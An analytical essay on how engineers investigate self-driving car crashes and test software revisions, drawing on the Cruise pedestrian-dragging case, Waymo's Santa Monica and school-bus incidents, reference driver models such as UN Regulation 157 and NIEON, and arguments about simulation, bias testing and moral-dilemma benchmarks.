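After a crash or near miss, engineers have to find out whether a rule, a weight or a set of training examples needs revising. They recover the data the car recorded, reconstruct the event, look for the cause, simulate what would have happened if the car had acted differently, and propose a change.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

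### What the car records

Nearly all new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data on speed, throttle and braking around a crash. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds for future models. Under American rules, the recorder must save data when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 s. A collision with a pedestrian may not meet either condition. In the earlier example, the car hit a pedestrian at 21 km/h, but the impact changed the car's speed by less than 1 km/h, and hard braking adds only about 4 km/h within 0.15 s.

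UN Regulation 157 also requires automated lane-keeping systems to log certain events, such as when the system switches on, prompts the human to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Neither log records why the car acted as it did.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder that would work like an aircraft's flight data recorder, continuously storing what a robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that investigators need both kinds of data to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. For a planner that scores trajectories, the box would have to store the objects the software detected, its forecasts, the best few trajectories with their scores, and any rule that excluded a trajectory. A single learned network doesn't produce such a list, so investigators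 would need its exact inputs and a copy of the version in use at the time to run it again.

NHTSA already asks for much of this after a crash. After the Santa Monica collision, it asked Waymo for video from 30 seconds before contact, the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and an explanation of its decisions. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions, but the answers are blank.

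A good record is also of little use to an investigator who sees only part of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to Cruise's later summary of the order, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. After a judge at California's utilities regulator directed the company to file the report, Cruise (2024) told the regulator that it was public. Koopman (2024), an analysis by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, describes a 109-page legal report and an 86-page technical one with redactions. The public therefore knows an unusual amount about this crash, but the information comes from investigators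 whom the company chose and paid.

### Finding the stage at fault

Engineers can find the faulty stage by correcting the software's picture of the event one stage at a time and rerunning the software after each correction. They first replace what the car perceived with what was there. If the car now behaves properly, perception was at fault. If it doesn't, they also replace its predictions with what the other road users actually did. If that fixes the behavior, prediction was at fault; otherwise, the fault lies in planning. A rule may have excluded a better trajectory, or the planner may never have generated one. If the better trajectory was available but scored worse, the cost function may put the wrong value on an outcome.

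When a single network turns sensor data into commands, engineers cannot swap out its stages, but they can edit its input, for instance by making a half-hidden pedestrian fully visible, and see whether the output changes.

Exponent's findings on the Cruise crash point mainly to perception errors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

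The official record fits this account. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that a defect could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated November 2, names the collision detection subsystem in 950 vehicles as the faulty part. Cruise's remedy was to update that subsystem. It had already taken its driverless fleet off the road on October 26, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023).

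The planning rule that made the car pull over after a minor collision also contributed. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, which is sensible as long as nobody is under the car. A stricter rule would keep the car still until its sensors confirmed that the space under and around it was clear. That would have prevented the dragging even with the same perception errors, but it would also leave cars blocking the road after trivial bumps, perhaps in front of an ambulance.

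### Why a heavier weight does not fix a missed pedestrian

After a crash like this, raising the weight on harm to pedestrians may look like the obvious ethical response. But the weight only multiplies a risk that the software has already estimated. Suppose that a planner brakes hard when

w × p × H > C

where w is the weight on injury, p is the probability of hitting a person, H is the expected harm and C is the cost the planner assigns to hard braking. If the perception software misses the person completely, p is 0, and so is the left-hand side, whatever the weight. The Cruise car's software had no person in the right place, so no weight on pedestrian harm would have kept it still.

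Engineers are more tempted to raise the weight when the software partly detects a pedestrian. With invented values of w = 1, H = 0.5 and C = 0.05, the car brakes when p is above 10%. If the software detects a pedestrian in poor light but puts p at only 1%, raising the weight to just over 10 would make the car brake. The car would then also brake hard for every shadow or plastic bag with a p a little over 1%. It would give the risk to correctly detected people ten times as much weight as before, so it might not pass an ordinary cyclist. If someone repaired the detector a year later, the car would be far too cautious until somebody remembered to lower the weight.

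Engineers should change a weight when the software had correct information and still chose the worse outcome. Waymo's collision with the utility pole in Phoenix is closer to this case, because the software had given the pole a damage score that was too low.

### Replaying the event with another action

Once engineers have a likely cause, they can replay the scene with a different action. They should first run the old software and check that it crashes in the same way, because otherwise the reconstruction has missed something. They also need to vary whatever the records leave uncertain. In the earlier example, a pedestrian stepped out 10 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. If the reconstruction could be wrong by a metre either way, immediate braking at 8 m/s² gives these results for the old software and for a revision that makes the car approach at 47 km/h:

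| Distance to pedestrian | Old: 50 km/h | Revised: 47 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m | hits at 25 km/h | hits at 19 km/h |
| 10 m | hits at 21 km/h | hits at 12 km/h |
| 11 m | hits at 15 km/h | stops |

The one-metre uncertainty changes the old car's impact speed by 10 km/h, so nobody could state that speed precisely. But the revision helps at every distance, so engineers can be confident that it helps without knowing which row is correct.

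For the Cruise crash, the alternative is easy to simulate because the car just stays still and does not drag the woman. Most alternatives also affect what other people do. If a car approaches more slowly, a pedestrian may see it and wait, or may be further across the road when it arrives. A replay of everyone's recorded movements misses this, as the fixed traffic in the Munich tests did. Simulated people who react are more realistic, but the result then depends on how well the engineers have modelled them.

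Someone also has to decide when the replay starts, because almost any crash becomes unavoidable if it starts late enough. After one of its cars hit an opening car door in January 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said contact was unavoidable. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, perhaps because someone had just parked in a busy shopping street, and would have slowed down or moved over. Zoox had not released video, so outsiders could not tell.

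### The child in Santa Monica

The choice of starting point matters just as much for the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into the next street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead, and entered the Waymo car's path.

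The car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. An adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the impact. In its account, the NTSB confirms Waymo's figure for the approach speed but gives no speed at impact. Waymo is the only public source for the claims that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

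If the car and the human in Waymo's comparison both brake at 8 m/s², the braking formula gives 3.2 m for the car to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.2 m for the human to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking about 2 m later, which at 17 mph is about a quarter of a second. That is a modest advantage for the car, so Waymo's comparison is plausible in terms of reaction time.

Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the 14 mph figure. Waymo calls its model peer-reviewed, but peer review of a model does not verify the numbers a company enters for one collision. Koopman criticises what the model leaves out but does not recalculate its result. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, asks Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

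Koopman objects that Waymo's reference model of an attentive human driver tests only the reaction to a visible child, not caution before the child comes into view. In the Axios article, he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA is investigating the same issue. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car showed appropriate caution.

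The earlier calculation supports Koopman, since a car approaching at 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. So the car would have avoided the collision by keeping to the slower zone's 15 mph limit for another second or two, provided she stepped out the same distance ahead of it.

If Waymo's account is right, perception worked, since the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. No software could have predicted that this particular child would appear, but it could have estimated the chance that someone would step out from a queue of cars beside a school. That estimate protects people only if the planner slows the car in response. If investigators find a fault, it will therefore probably be in the planning rules for speed near hidden spaces. Those rules involve a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much travel time to give up to reduce a small risk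 of hitting a child.

### A fix followed by more violations

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to Waymo's recall report, the defect behind its school-bus recall began with a software release on August 20, 2025, that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The release did not change existing features meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and those features could then make it drive on.

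NHTSA began investigating in October after media reports of a case in Atlanta, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records. Waymo's own report gives this sequence:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release across its fleet |
| September 22 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such cases and find the cause |
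| October 30 | A safety committee decides on an update outside the normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the update in stages |
| December 2 | The company's safety board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall therefore came after the repair. It documented an update that every affected car had already received.

In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured it on November 5 that updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the update until November 17, so some of those five cars may have been running the old software. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports better evidence that violations continued after the update: by December 1 the district had recorded a twentieth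 citation, which it said came after the fix. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the number of violations since the update at four or more by late January.

One of the later events had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this, because it dealt with a car that left to get out of the bus's way. The query suggests that the perception software had low confidence, but the agent made the decisive mistake. Waymo had also designed the system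 so that one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars perform better around school buses than people do, while Koopman writes that the available data suggest the cars are perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers commit violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and neither the officer nor Koopman gives that figure.

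In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents in its investigation had happened after November 17, 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) adds that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo reports no citations since March. The update may still have helped, because the defective release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and NHTSA then had nearly a year to find later cases. But the cars still did not reliably stay put, as the update was supposed to make them do. NHTSA will also try to identify what caused the later incidents, which may show whether the original defect survived or other faults had been present all along.

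### Near misses, and what crash files leave out

Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases, yet they led to a recall and two federal investigations. Most evidence about dangerous behaviour comes from events like these because serious crashes are rare. Suppose a version of the software hits a pedestrian once in 10 million miles and has a near miss with one every 50,000 miles. Over a million miles, engineers can expect about 20 near misses and will probably see no collision. If a revision halves both rates, the improvement will show only in the near misses. Minor collisions can also reveal dangerous behaviour. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describes how the company investigated and issued a recall after one car braked late behind a city bus and damaged its own fender.

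A company that finds near misses by searching its cars' own logs may miss a case where the car passed close to someone it never detected. Outside records help find such cases, such as video of passing vehicles from the cameras on Austin's school buses. Counting hard braking as a near miss is also a problem, because a revision that makes the car brake less readily will lower the count while making crashes more likely.

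Studying only the events that ended badly can lead engineers to the wrong revision. Suppose a car meets 1,000 emergencies, brakes in its lane in 900 of them and swerves in the other 100. It crashes in 18 of the emergencies where it brakes (2%) and 6 of those where it swerves (6%). An engineer who reads only the crash files will see that the car braked in 18 of 24 crashes, or 75%, and may conclude that it should brake less and swerve more, even though it crashed at a higher rate when it swerved. Comparing the two rates is fair only if the two groups of emergencies were equally difficult.

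Luck also affects which events reach the engineers. A car that drives past a queue at a school at 17 mph takes the same risk whether or not a child runs out, but the trip leads to an investigation only if one does. For every crash they study, engineers should therefore also look at similar situations where nothing happened. Waymo is well placed to do this for school buses, since it says its cars meet thousands of them every week.

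### What a proposed revision should record

NHTSA's questions to Waymo about Santa Monica contain a good starting point for a change record. For every relevant modification in the previous three years, the agency asked for the date, a detailed description, the reason, the vehicles affected, and the software versions before and after. It also asked whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version, whether the new component would work with earlier ones, and what changes Waymo expected to make in the next 120 days.

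An investigator could learn from this what changed and why, but not what the engineers expected to happen. A proposal should include the expected result in advance, with a range, so that others can later compare it with what happened. It should also identify who becomes safer and who becomes less safe, because total safety can improve while one group becomes less safe. A fault or a fix can also burden people whom the company's data may not cover. Education Week (2026) reports, for example, that a school district asked its bus drivers to take extra care when a Waymo was near a scheduled stop.

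A record for an invented revision in response to the Santa Monica collision might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | At school drop-off and pick-up times, pass queues that hide the pavement at no more than 15 mph |
| Reason | Collision at under 6 mph after an approach at 17 mph; suspected fault in planning, not perception |
| Expected effect | The car stops in the replay if the girl steps out at the same distance; engineers still have to test other distances and ordinary school streets |
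| Who gains | Children and adults who step out from between vehicles |
| Who loses | Passengers, who lose about 3.5 seconds per 200 m compared with 17 mph; possibly people in the car, if drivers behind follow too closely |
| How to reverse it | Switch off the speed limit separately from the rest of the release; review it if rear-end collisions rise above a level set beforehand |

The last entry is easy for a single speed limit and much harder for a learned model. Engineers can reinstall the old network, but they cannot undo one behaviour and leave the others. Undoing Waymo's August release would probably have stopped the school-bus violations it caused, but it would also have removed any improvements from the new predictions. A company can sometimes restrict where or when its cars drive while it prepares a better fix. The Austin school district asked Waymo to do this during the hours when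 children were boarding and leaving buses, and says Waymo refused.

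## Testing a revised version on crash scenarios

Engineers can only test a revision against a statement that could turn out to be false. "The car protects human life" is too vague. "At school pick-up times, the car drives no faster than 15 mph past a queue that hides the pavement" can be tested, because a single run at 17 mph would refute it. Engineers call such a statement a property, and a new version behaves as intended if it has every property on their list.

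Someone has to translate each target into a property:

| Target | A property that a test can check |
|---|---|
| Human life ranks above property | If braking would hit a person and a swerve would only scrape an empty parked car, the car swerves |
| No weighting by gender | Changing only a pedestrian's apparent gender changes the impact speed by less than 1 km/h |
| A swerve must be at least as safe as braking | The swerve exposes no road user to more risk than braking would |
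| The school-bus repair works | The car stays still until the bus folds in its stop arm |

The third property protects each road user separately, although UN Regulation 157 does not make clear whether it requires this. If lawmakers don't settle the question, a test engineer will have to. Hölzer objects that testing self-improving software requires a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which nobody has yet found. Hölzer is right that no complete definition exists, but a partial list of properties is still useful, because a car that fails any of them needs attention whatever else the full definition would contain.

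### Checking written rules

With a written formula, engineers can check some properties for every possible input at once, without simulating crashes. For example, they can check that raising a person's risk, with everything else unchanged, never improves a trajectory's score. A program called a solver can search for permitted values that violate this property, and if it establishes that there are none, that amounts to a proof. A solver would have found such values in the Munich preprint's responsibility formula, where enough blame makes harm to a person count as a benefit. It would find none in the formula in Geisslinger's dissertation, which corrects this mistake.

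A solver can also show that two properties conflict. For example, the first property in the table conflicts with a literal reading of Regulation 157. No software can satisfy both, and engineers should know this before they spend weeks testing.

A proof about the formula doesn't rule out sensors missing a pedestrian or errors in the code that implements the formula. Proofs about large neural networks are much harder, so engineers mostly have to run the network and see what it does.

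### Varying the scene in simulation

A simulator lets engineers repeat one scene with different speeds, distances, walking paths, road grip and light. Testing every combination of six such quantities with ten values each would take a million runs, and urban driving involves far more than six. Engineers therefore have to choose which versions of a scene to run, and their choice affects the result.

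A car travelling at 50 km/h, with brakes that act after 0.2 s, needs about 14.8 m to stop. If engineers test pedestrian distances spread evenly between 5 and 25 m, the car hits the pedestrian in 49% of runs. With a range of 10 to 30 m, it does so in 24%. The software is the same in both tests, so a failure rate means little unless the range is also reported. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined this problem for the motorway scenes in Regulation 157 and found that the effect of such choices depends on the type of scene, the pass criteria and the model of a human driver used for comparison.

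### The competent driver in UN Regulation 157

No car could avoid every collision in a hard set of scenes, so testers run a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a competent or attentive human driver, through the same scenes to set the pass mark. Regulation 157 offers two such models as guidance for three motorway situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane to reveal a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the system must avoid the collisions that are preventable according to the models, and can only reduce the severity of the rest.

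In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 s. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s². From these values one can work out the smallest gap at which this driver avoids a crash with a car cutting in at a steady 80 km/h. The last column gives the gap for a machine that brakes in the same way but reacts in 0.2 s:

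| Speed of the car behind | Gap the model driver needs | Gap the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 10.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 130 km/h | 32.7 m | 19.5 m |

If a car cuts in 25 m ahead of one doing 130 km/h, the model driver crashes, so the collision counts as unpreventable even though the machine could avoid it by braking. "Unpreventable" here therefore covers more than the unavoidable crashes discussed so far. Both models can only brake, so it may also cover collisions that a driver could have avoided by steering into an empty lane. Leaving out steering is a serious omission because, at motorway speeds, steering needs much less room than braking.

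Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, an undistracted driver had braked for a car cutting in. They reconstructed the movements of both cars, then replaced the human driver with each model:

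| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but did not crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model does not match the competent and careful driver it is supposed to represent, and that the second seems too careful. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, since the human drivers avoided all 38 crashes. The researchers selected only near-crashes, which guaranteed that the humans succeeded, but just three of the 685 events they started with were crashes, so leaving those out cannot explain much of this result.

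The verdict on the second model is less secure. The original study used hard braking as one of the signs of a near-crash, so it would often have left out drivers who eased off as soon as the other car began to drift. The humans in the sample therefore probably reacted later than careful drivers usually do, and a model that brakes before them may simply be careful.

A reference driver that brakes too late makes more collisions count as unpreventable, so a mediocre system can pass, while one that brakes too early makes the test stricter.

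Newer UN rules, adopted in June 2026, also cover fully automated cars. UN News (2026) reports that such a car must match or exceed a competent human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers may choose their own method of comparison as long as they explain it, and the guidance doesn't presume that any one method is better. This avoids writing a flawed driver model into law, but it also lets two companies pass quite different tests.

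### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a model of a human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). This driver is sober and never looks away from the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no human drives like this all the time.

NIEON's response time rises in a straight line with the time a surprising event takes to unfold:

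response time = a + b × (duration of the surprising event)

Waymo's researchers fitted the line to recordings of drivers who were watching the road. Lowering *a* makes the modelled driver react sooner, and Waymo uses a smaller value for scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, so its cars face a stricter comparison in those scenes. The researchers simulate NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep only the best result. This favours NIEON, because a human has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing the outcome. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, calls NIEON pioneering because it steers as well as brakes.

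Kusano and colleagues used the test to help decide whether Waymo could start driverless taxi services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. They drew scenes from crash records, recordings of ordinary driving, Waymo's own test drives and expert knowledge. The final set contained more than 13,000 scenes in which another road user does something surprising, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They ran the new software in every scene and counted collisions and serious injury events. A crash counts as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of an injury of level 3 or higher (on the same scale as in the Munich planner) is at least 10% for adult pedestrians and for cyclists, 5% for collisions between vehicles, or 1.5% for child pedestrians.

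They sorted the scenes into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every group, across all scenes with vehicles, and across all scenes with pedestrians or cyclists. A gain for car occupants therefore could not hide a loss for pedestrians. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), similarly recommends comparisons that show how risk shifts between parts of the population.

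The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions it or NIEON had, so readers cannot tell by how much. All six authors worked for Waymo, and they report no outside check of the result. Their main evidence that NIEON is a demanding standard comes from an earlier Waymo study with two of the same authors, in which NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in reconstructed fatal crashes. Olleja and colleagues tested only the UN models, so their work doesn't show how NIEON would have done on the same near-crashes.

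The result is also out of date. In 2022 these services used streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph. Waymo's cars have since driven on freeways, and the company has replaced the software, so a pass in 2022 is evidence about the method rather than the cars now in service.

The method has important gaps for unavoidable crashes. Waymo limits the number of test scenes in which NIEON cannot avoid a collision. Kusano and colleagues reason that more such scenes would not affect the comparison, because the car and NIEON would have the same outcome. That is true of the number of collisions but not their severity, since one car may hit a pedestrian at 15 km/h where another hits her at 35 km/h. The threshold also puts a 12% chance of serious injury in the same category as a 60% chance. Finally, the test does not estimate the risk that the car's hard braking or swerving will surprise somebody else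 and cause another collision, although that risk often determines whether braking or swerving is better.

### Replays and the test track

By replaying reconstructed crashes, engineers learn which scenes their invented set lacks. Before Waymo launched in San Francisco, its test drivers sometimes took over from the software in situations where simulation indicated a collision would otherwise have followed. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 such events and found that the existing set did not cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the set did not include. Waymo added scenes to fill the gaps. Covering three-quarters of the events is fairly good for a set that people mostly designed in advance, but the missing quarter suggests that a company should expect many omissions when it enters a new city.

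Engineers can test the real car, with its brakes and sensors, on a closed track. Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of the simulated scenes there, with soft mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. A specialist sits behind the wheel but lets the car continue even if it is about to hit a mannequin. These tests mainly check the simulator. It must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, and in most scenes the simulated car must be at least as far along as the real one at the same moment, which generally means that it brakes no better than the real car.

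These conditions make the simulator overestimate the danger, which is a sensible precaution when testing whether the car is safe enough. They are less suitable for choosing between manoeuvres, because a simulator that underestimates braking but models steering correctly will be biased towards swerving. A collision total can also hide errors, since a simulator that adds a false collision and misses a real one still gives the correct total. Engineers should therefore compare simulated and real impact speeds scene by scene, separately for braking and swerving.

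Track tests can't validate everything. A mannequin can't step back from an approaching car as a pedestrian might, and Waymo's track comparison uses only soft targets, so it doesn't directly check simulated collisions with other vehicles. The simulator also assumes a fixed running time for each part of the software, and the real car is faster than that 95% of the time. This is cautious for ordinary moments but leaves out the slowest 5%, which are the delays that matter in a crash if crowded, confusing scenes slow the software down most.

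Simulated people are another source of error. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) points out that many studies test cars against simulated drivers whose behaviour nobody has compared with real drivers' behaviour. If simulated drivers always brake in time for a car that swerves into their lane, swerving will look safer than it is. The 2026 UN rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers must combine these tools with track and road tests.

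### Comparing the new version with the old

A regression test runs each version through the same scenes to show whether a change has broken something that worked before. The total number of crashes is a poor guide to this. If the old version crashes in 20 of 1,000 scenes and the new one in 18, the revision may have fixed two scenes and left the rest alone, or fixed 12 and broken 10 others. Engineers need the list of newly broken scenes, because these may all involve the same kind of person or street.

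Kusano and colleagues describe a regression that was hard to interpret. In one group of simulated scenes in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, the new release had more collisions than the previous one. The previous release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new release braked earlier and harder, which the researchers considered more cautious, although it led to more collisions. Because the new release still met the standard, Waymo made no further changes.

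This may well have been the right decision, since a car passing close to a pedestrian has no margin if she changes pace. But the researchers judged the new behaviour to be better after they had seen it fail, and a company that often does this can explain away any regression. Writing down beforehand which measure takes priority would be more convincing. For example, the rule could be that a wider gap does not excuse extra collisions above a certain speed.

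The comparison with NIEON also became less informative. The car's earlier braking changed when NIEON began its evasive manoeuvre, and relative to NIEON the new version had only one extra collision. When a revision alters the benchmark as well as the car, engineers also need to compare the old and new versions of the car directly.

### The same scene with a different pedestrian

A paired test checks for unequal treatment by running a scene twice and changing only one feature of the pedestrian, such as apparent age, sex or skin tone. In this invented example, the car approaches at 50 km/h at dusk. The two simulated pedestrians have the same body, clothes and path:

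| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects her at | 15 m | 13 m |
| Brakes act after 0.2 s, at | 12.2 m | 10.2 m |
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Result | stops just in time | hits her at 20 km/h |

The planner treated both pedestrians identically. It receives no information about skin tone, and in each run the brakes act with full force 0.2 s after detection. The whole difference comes from the 2 m gap in detection distance. The camera image may have too little contrast at dusk, or the detector may have learned from too few pictures of darker-skinned people in poor light. To find out which, engineers can train a second detector on a more balanced set of pictures and run it on the same two scenes. If the gap disappears, the training data caused it. If it remains, they may need a better camera or a lower speed at dusk.

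If the car detected the pedestrians at the same distance but braked later for one of them, engineers would examine the prediction software or a learned planner that works directly from images. A planner trained on human driving could have learned to brake later for some people, as the Austin researchers feared.

One pair proves little, because a slightly different pose or shadow could reverse the result. Across 400 pairs, the outcome might be the same in 385. If the car hit only the darker-skinned pedestrian in 12 of the other 15 and only the lighter-skinned one in 3, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. Engineers who test 20 features this way should expect roughly one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level, so they should repeat any suspicious result with new scenes. They also have to make sure that the editing software changed nothing else,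 since a pedestrian might be hard to detect just because the simulator renders their skin badly.

Age is difficult to isolate. A child is shorter than most adults and moves differently, so a car that reacts late to children may be doing so because of their size. Adding a short adult to the comparison helps separate age from size. Some differences by age are also deliberate. Waymo's injury threshold is stricter for children because the lower part of a car is more likely to strike them. The property therefore has to specify what should be equal. Equal impact speeds, for example, still leave an older person at greater risk of death.

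To run these tests, developers must record the features that the car is supposed to ignore. Hölzer makes the related point that developers must label groups of people in the training data before they can improve how well the software detects them. A company that avoids collecting such labels for the sake of equal treatment won't know whether its cars treat people equally.

### Where braking turns into swerving

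A planner that can brake in its lane or swerve has a switch point, where a tiny change in the scene changes its choice and therefore who is at risk. Engineers can find this point by repeated halving. If the car brakes for a pedestrian in the centre of its lane and swerves for one standing 1 m to the side, they next test 0.5 m, then the middle of whichever half contains the switch. Seven runs locate it to within 1 cm. Halving finds only one switch point, and a learned planner may have several within that metre, so engineers should first test at regular intervals, perhaps every 5 cm.

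The switch from braking to swerving is not a fault in itself, because there is often no sensible manoeuvre in between. If the two are about equally risky at that point, it matters little which the car chooses. But if the car hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h when she is 40 cm from the centre and misses everyone when she is 41 cm from it, the car should probably start swerving when she is closer to the centre.

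Sensor noise can make the planner keep changing its choice when the pedestrian is near the position where that choice switches. The planner chooses again many times a second, and an error of 2 cm in the pedestrian's measured position may be enough to change the result each time. The car could then brake, begin to swerve and brake again, and end up neither slow enough nor far enough to the side. Engineers can test for this by placing the pedestrian exactly at the switching position, adding realistic noise and counting how often the plan changes. One remedy is to make the planner keep its current manoeuvre unless another is better by a fixed margin, but too large a margin will keep the car on a bad course after the pedestrian has moved.

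The point where the car switches from braking to swerving can also reveal a regression that ordinary tests miss. If a revision moves that point from 40 cm to 55 cm, the car will brake for pedestrians between the two positions, where it used to swerve. A test with pedestrians only at 0 m and 1 m would show no change. A small cut to one weight had the same kind of effect in the earlier brake-or-swerve example.

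### Tuning to known tests

A company that knows the test scenes can improve its results without improving its cars. ITF warns that manufacturers may overfit to predefined scenarios, tuning their software to those particular scenes, and it wants authorities to keep updating and randomising them. Overfitting can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers fix the failures they see. After 20 releases, they have adjusted the software to the same 13,000 scenes 20 times.

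Changing the scenes each time makes it harder to compare one release with the next, which is why Kusano and colleagues defend a fixed set. A company can have both advantages if it keeps a fixed set for regression tests and a hidden set of new scenes, drawn from the same ranges, for the final check. If a version passes 98% of the known scenes but only 90% of the hidden ones, the difference is a rough measure of how far its engineers have tuned it to the known scenes. They should then replace any hidden scenes they have examined, because they could tune later versions to those too.

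Learned planners need a stricter separation between training and test data. If a real near miss is used to create both new training examples and a new test scene, a pass may only show that the network has learned that one event. Engineers should keep each event and all its variations in either the training data or the test set.

### Dilemmas as tests

Some researchers have proposed judging a car's ethics by how closely its choices match survey answers such as those from the Moral Machine. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that this is a category mistake. A benchmark consists of a data set and a way of scoring performance on it. Researchers can score software that labels photographs because they know what each photograph contains, but philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no correct answer. They vary the details of a case until people's intuitions change,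 then look for a principle that would explain the change. In LaCroix's view, Foot's tram case shows only that if people have certain intuitions, her distinction between kinds of duty explains why.

Survey answers show what the respondents think, which doesn't establish which decisions are ethical. A car that matches the majority's answer in 95% of cases is therefore not necessarily 95% ethical. LaCroix worries that researchers will forget this as the benchmark becomes established, and that companies will then advertise a high score as proof that a car is ethical.

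Someone who doubts that moral facts exist could reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but objects that researchers often present the results as a measure of ethics rather than opinion. He also concedes that dilemmas could validate software if people had already established which moral theory was correct.

That concession can be taken further than LaCroix takes it. A test needs an agreed standard, and a law or a company's published rule can provide one even if it isn't the final truth about ethics. German law, for example, forbids weighting people by personal characteristics. To check this, a tester can put a man in the car's left-hand path and a woman in the right-hand one, then swap them. If the car hits the man both times, it has failed, and the tester doesn't have to decide which of them it should have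 hit. Some choices are also wrong on almost any view. In the earlier case of the mother and child, a car that stays on course and kills both of them fails. LaCroix's argument rules out an overall ethics score but not tests like these.

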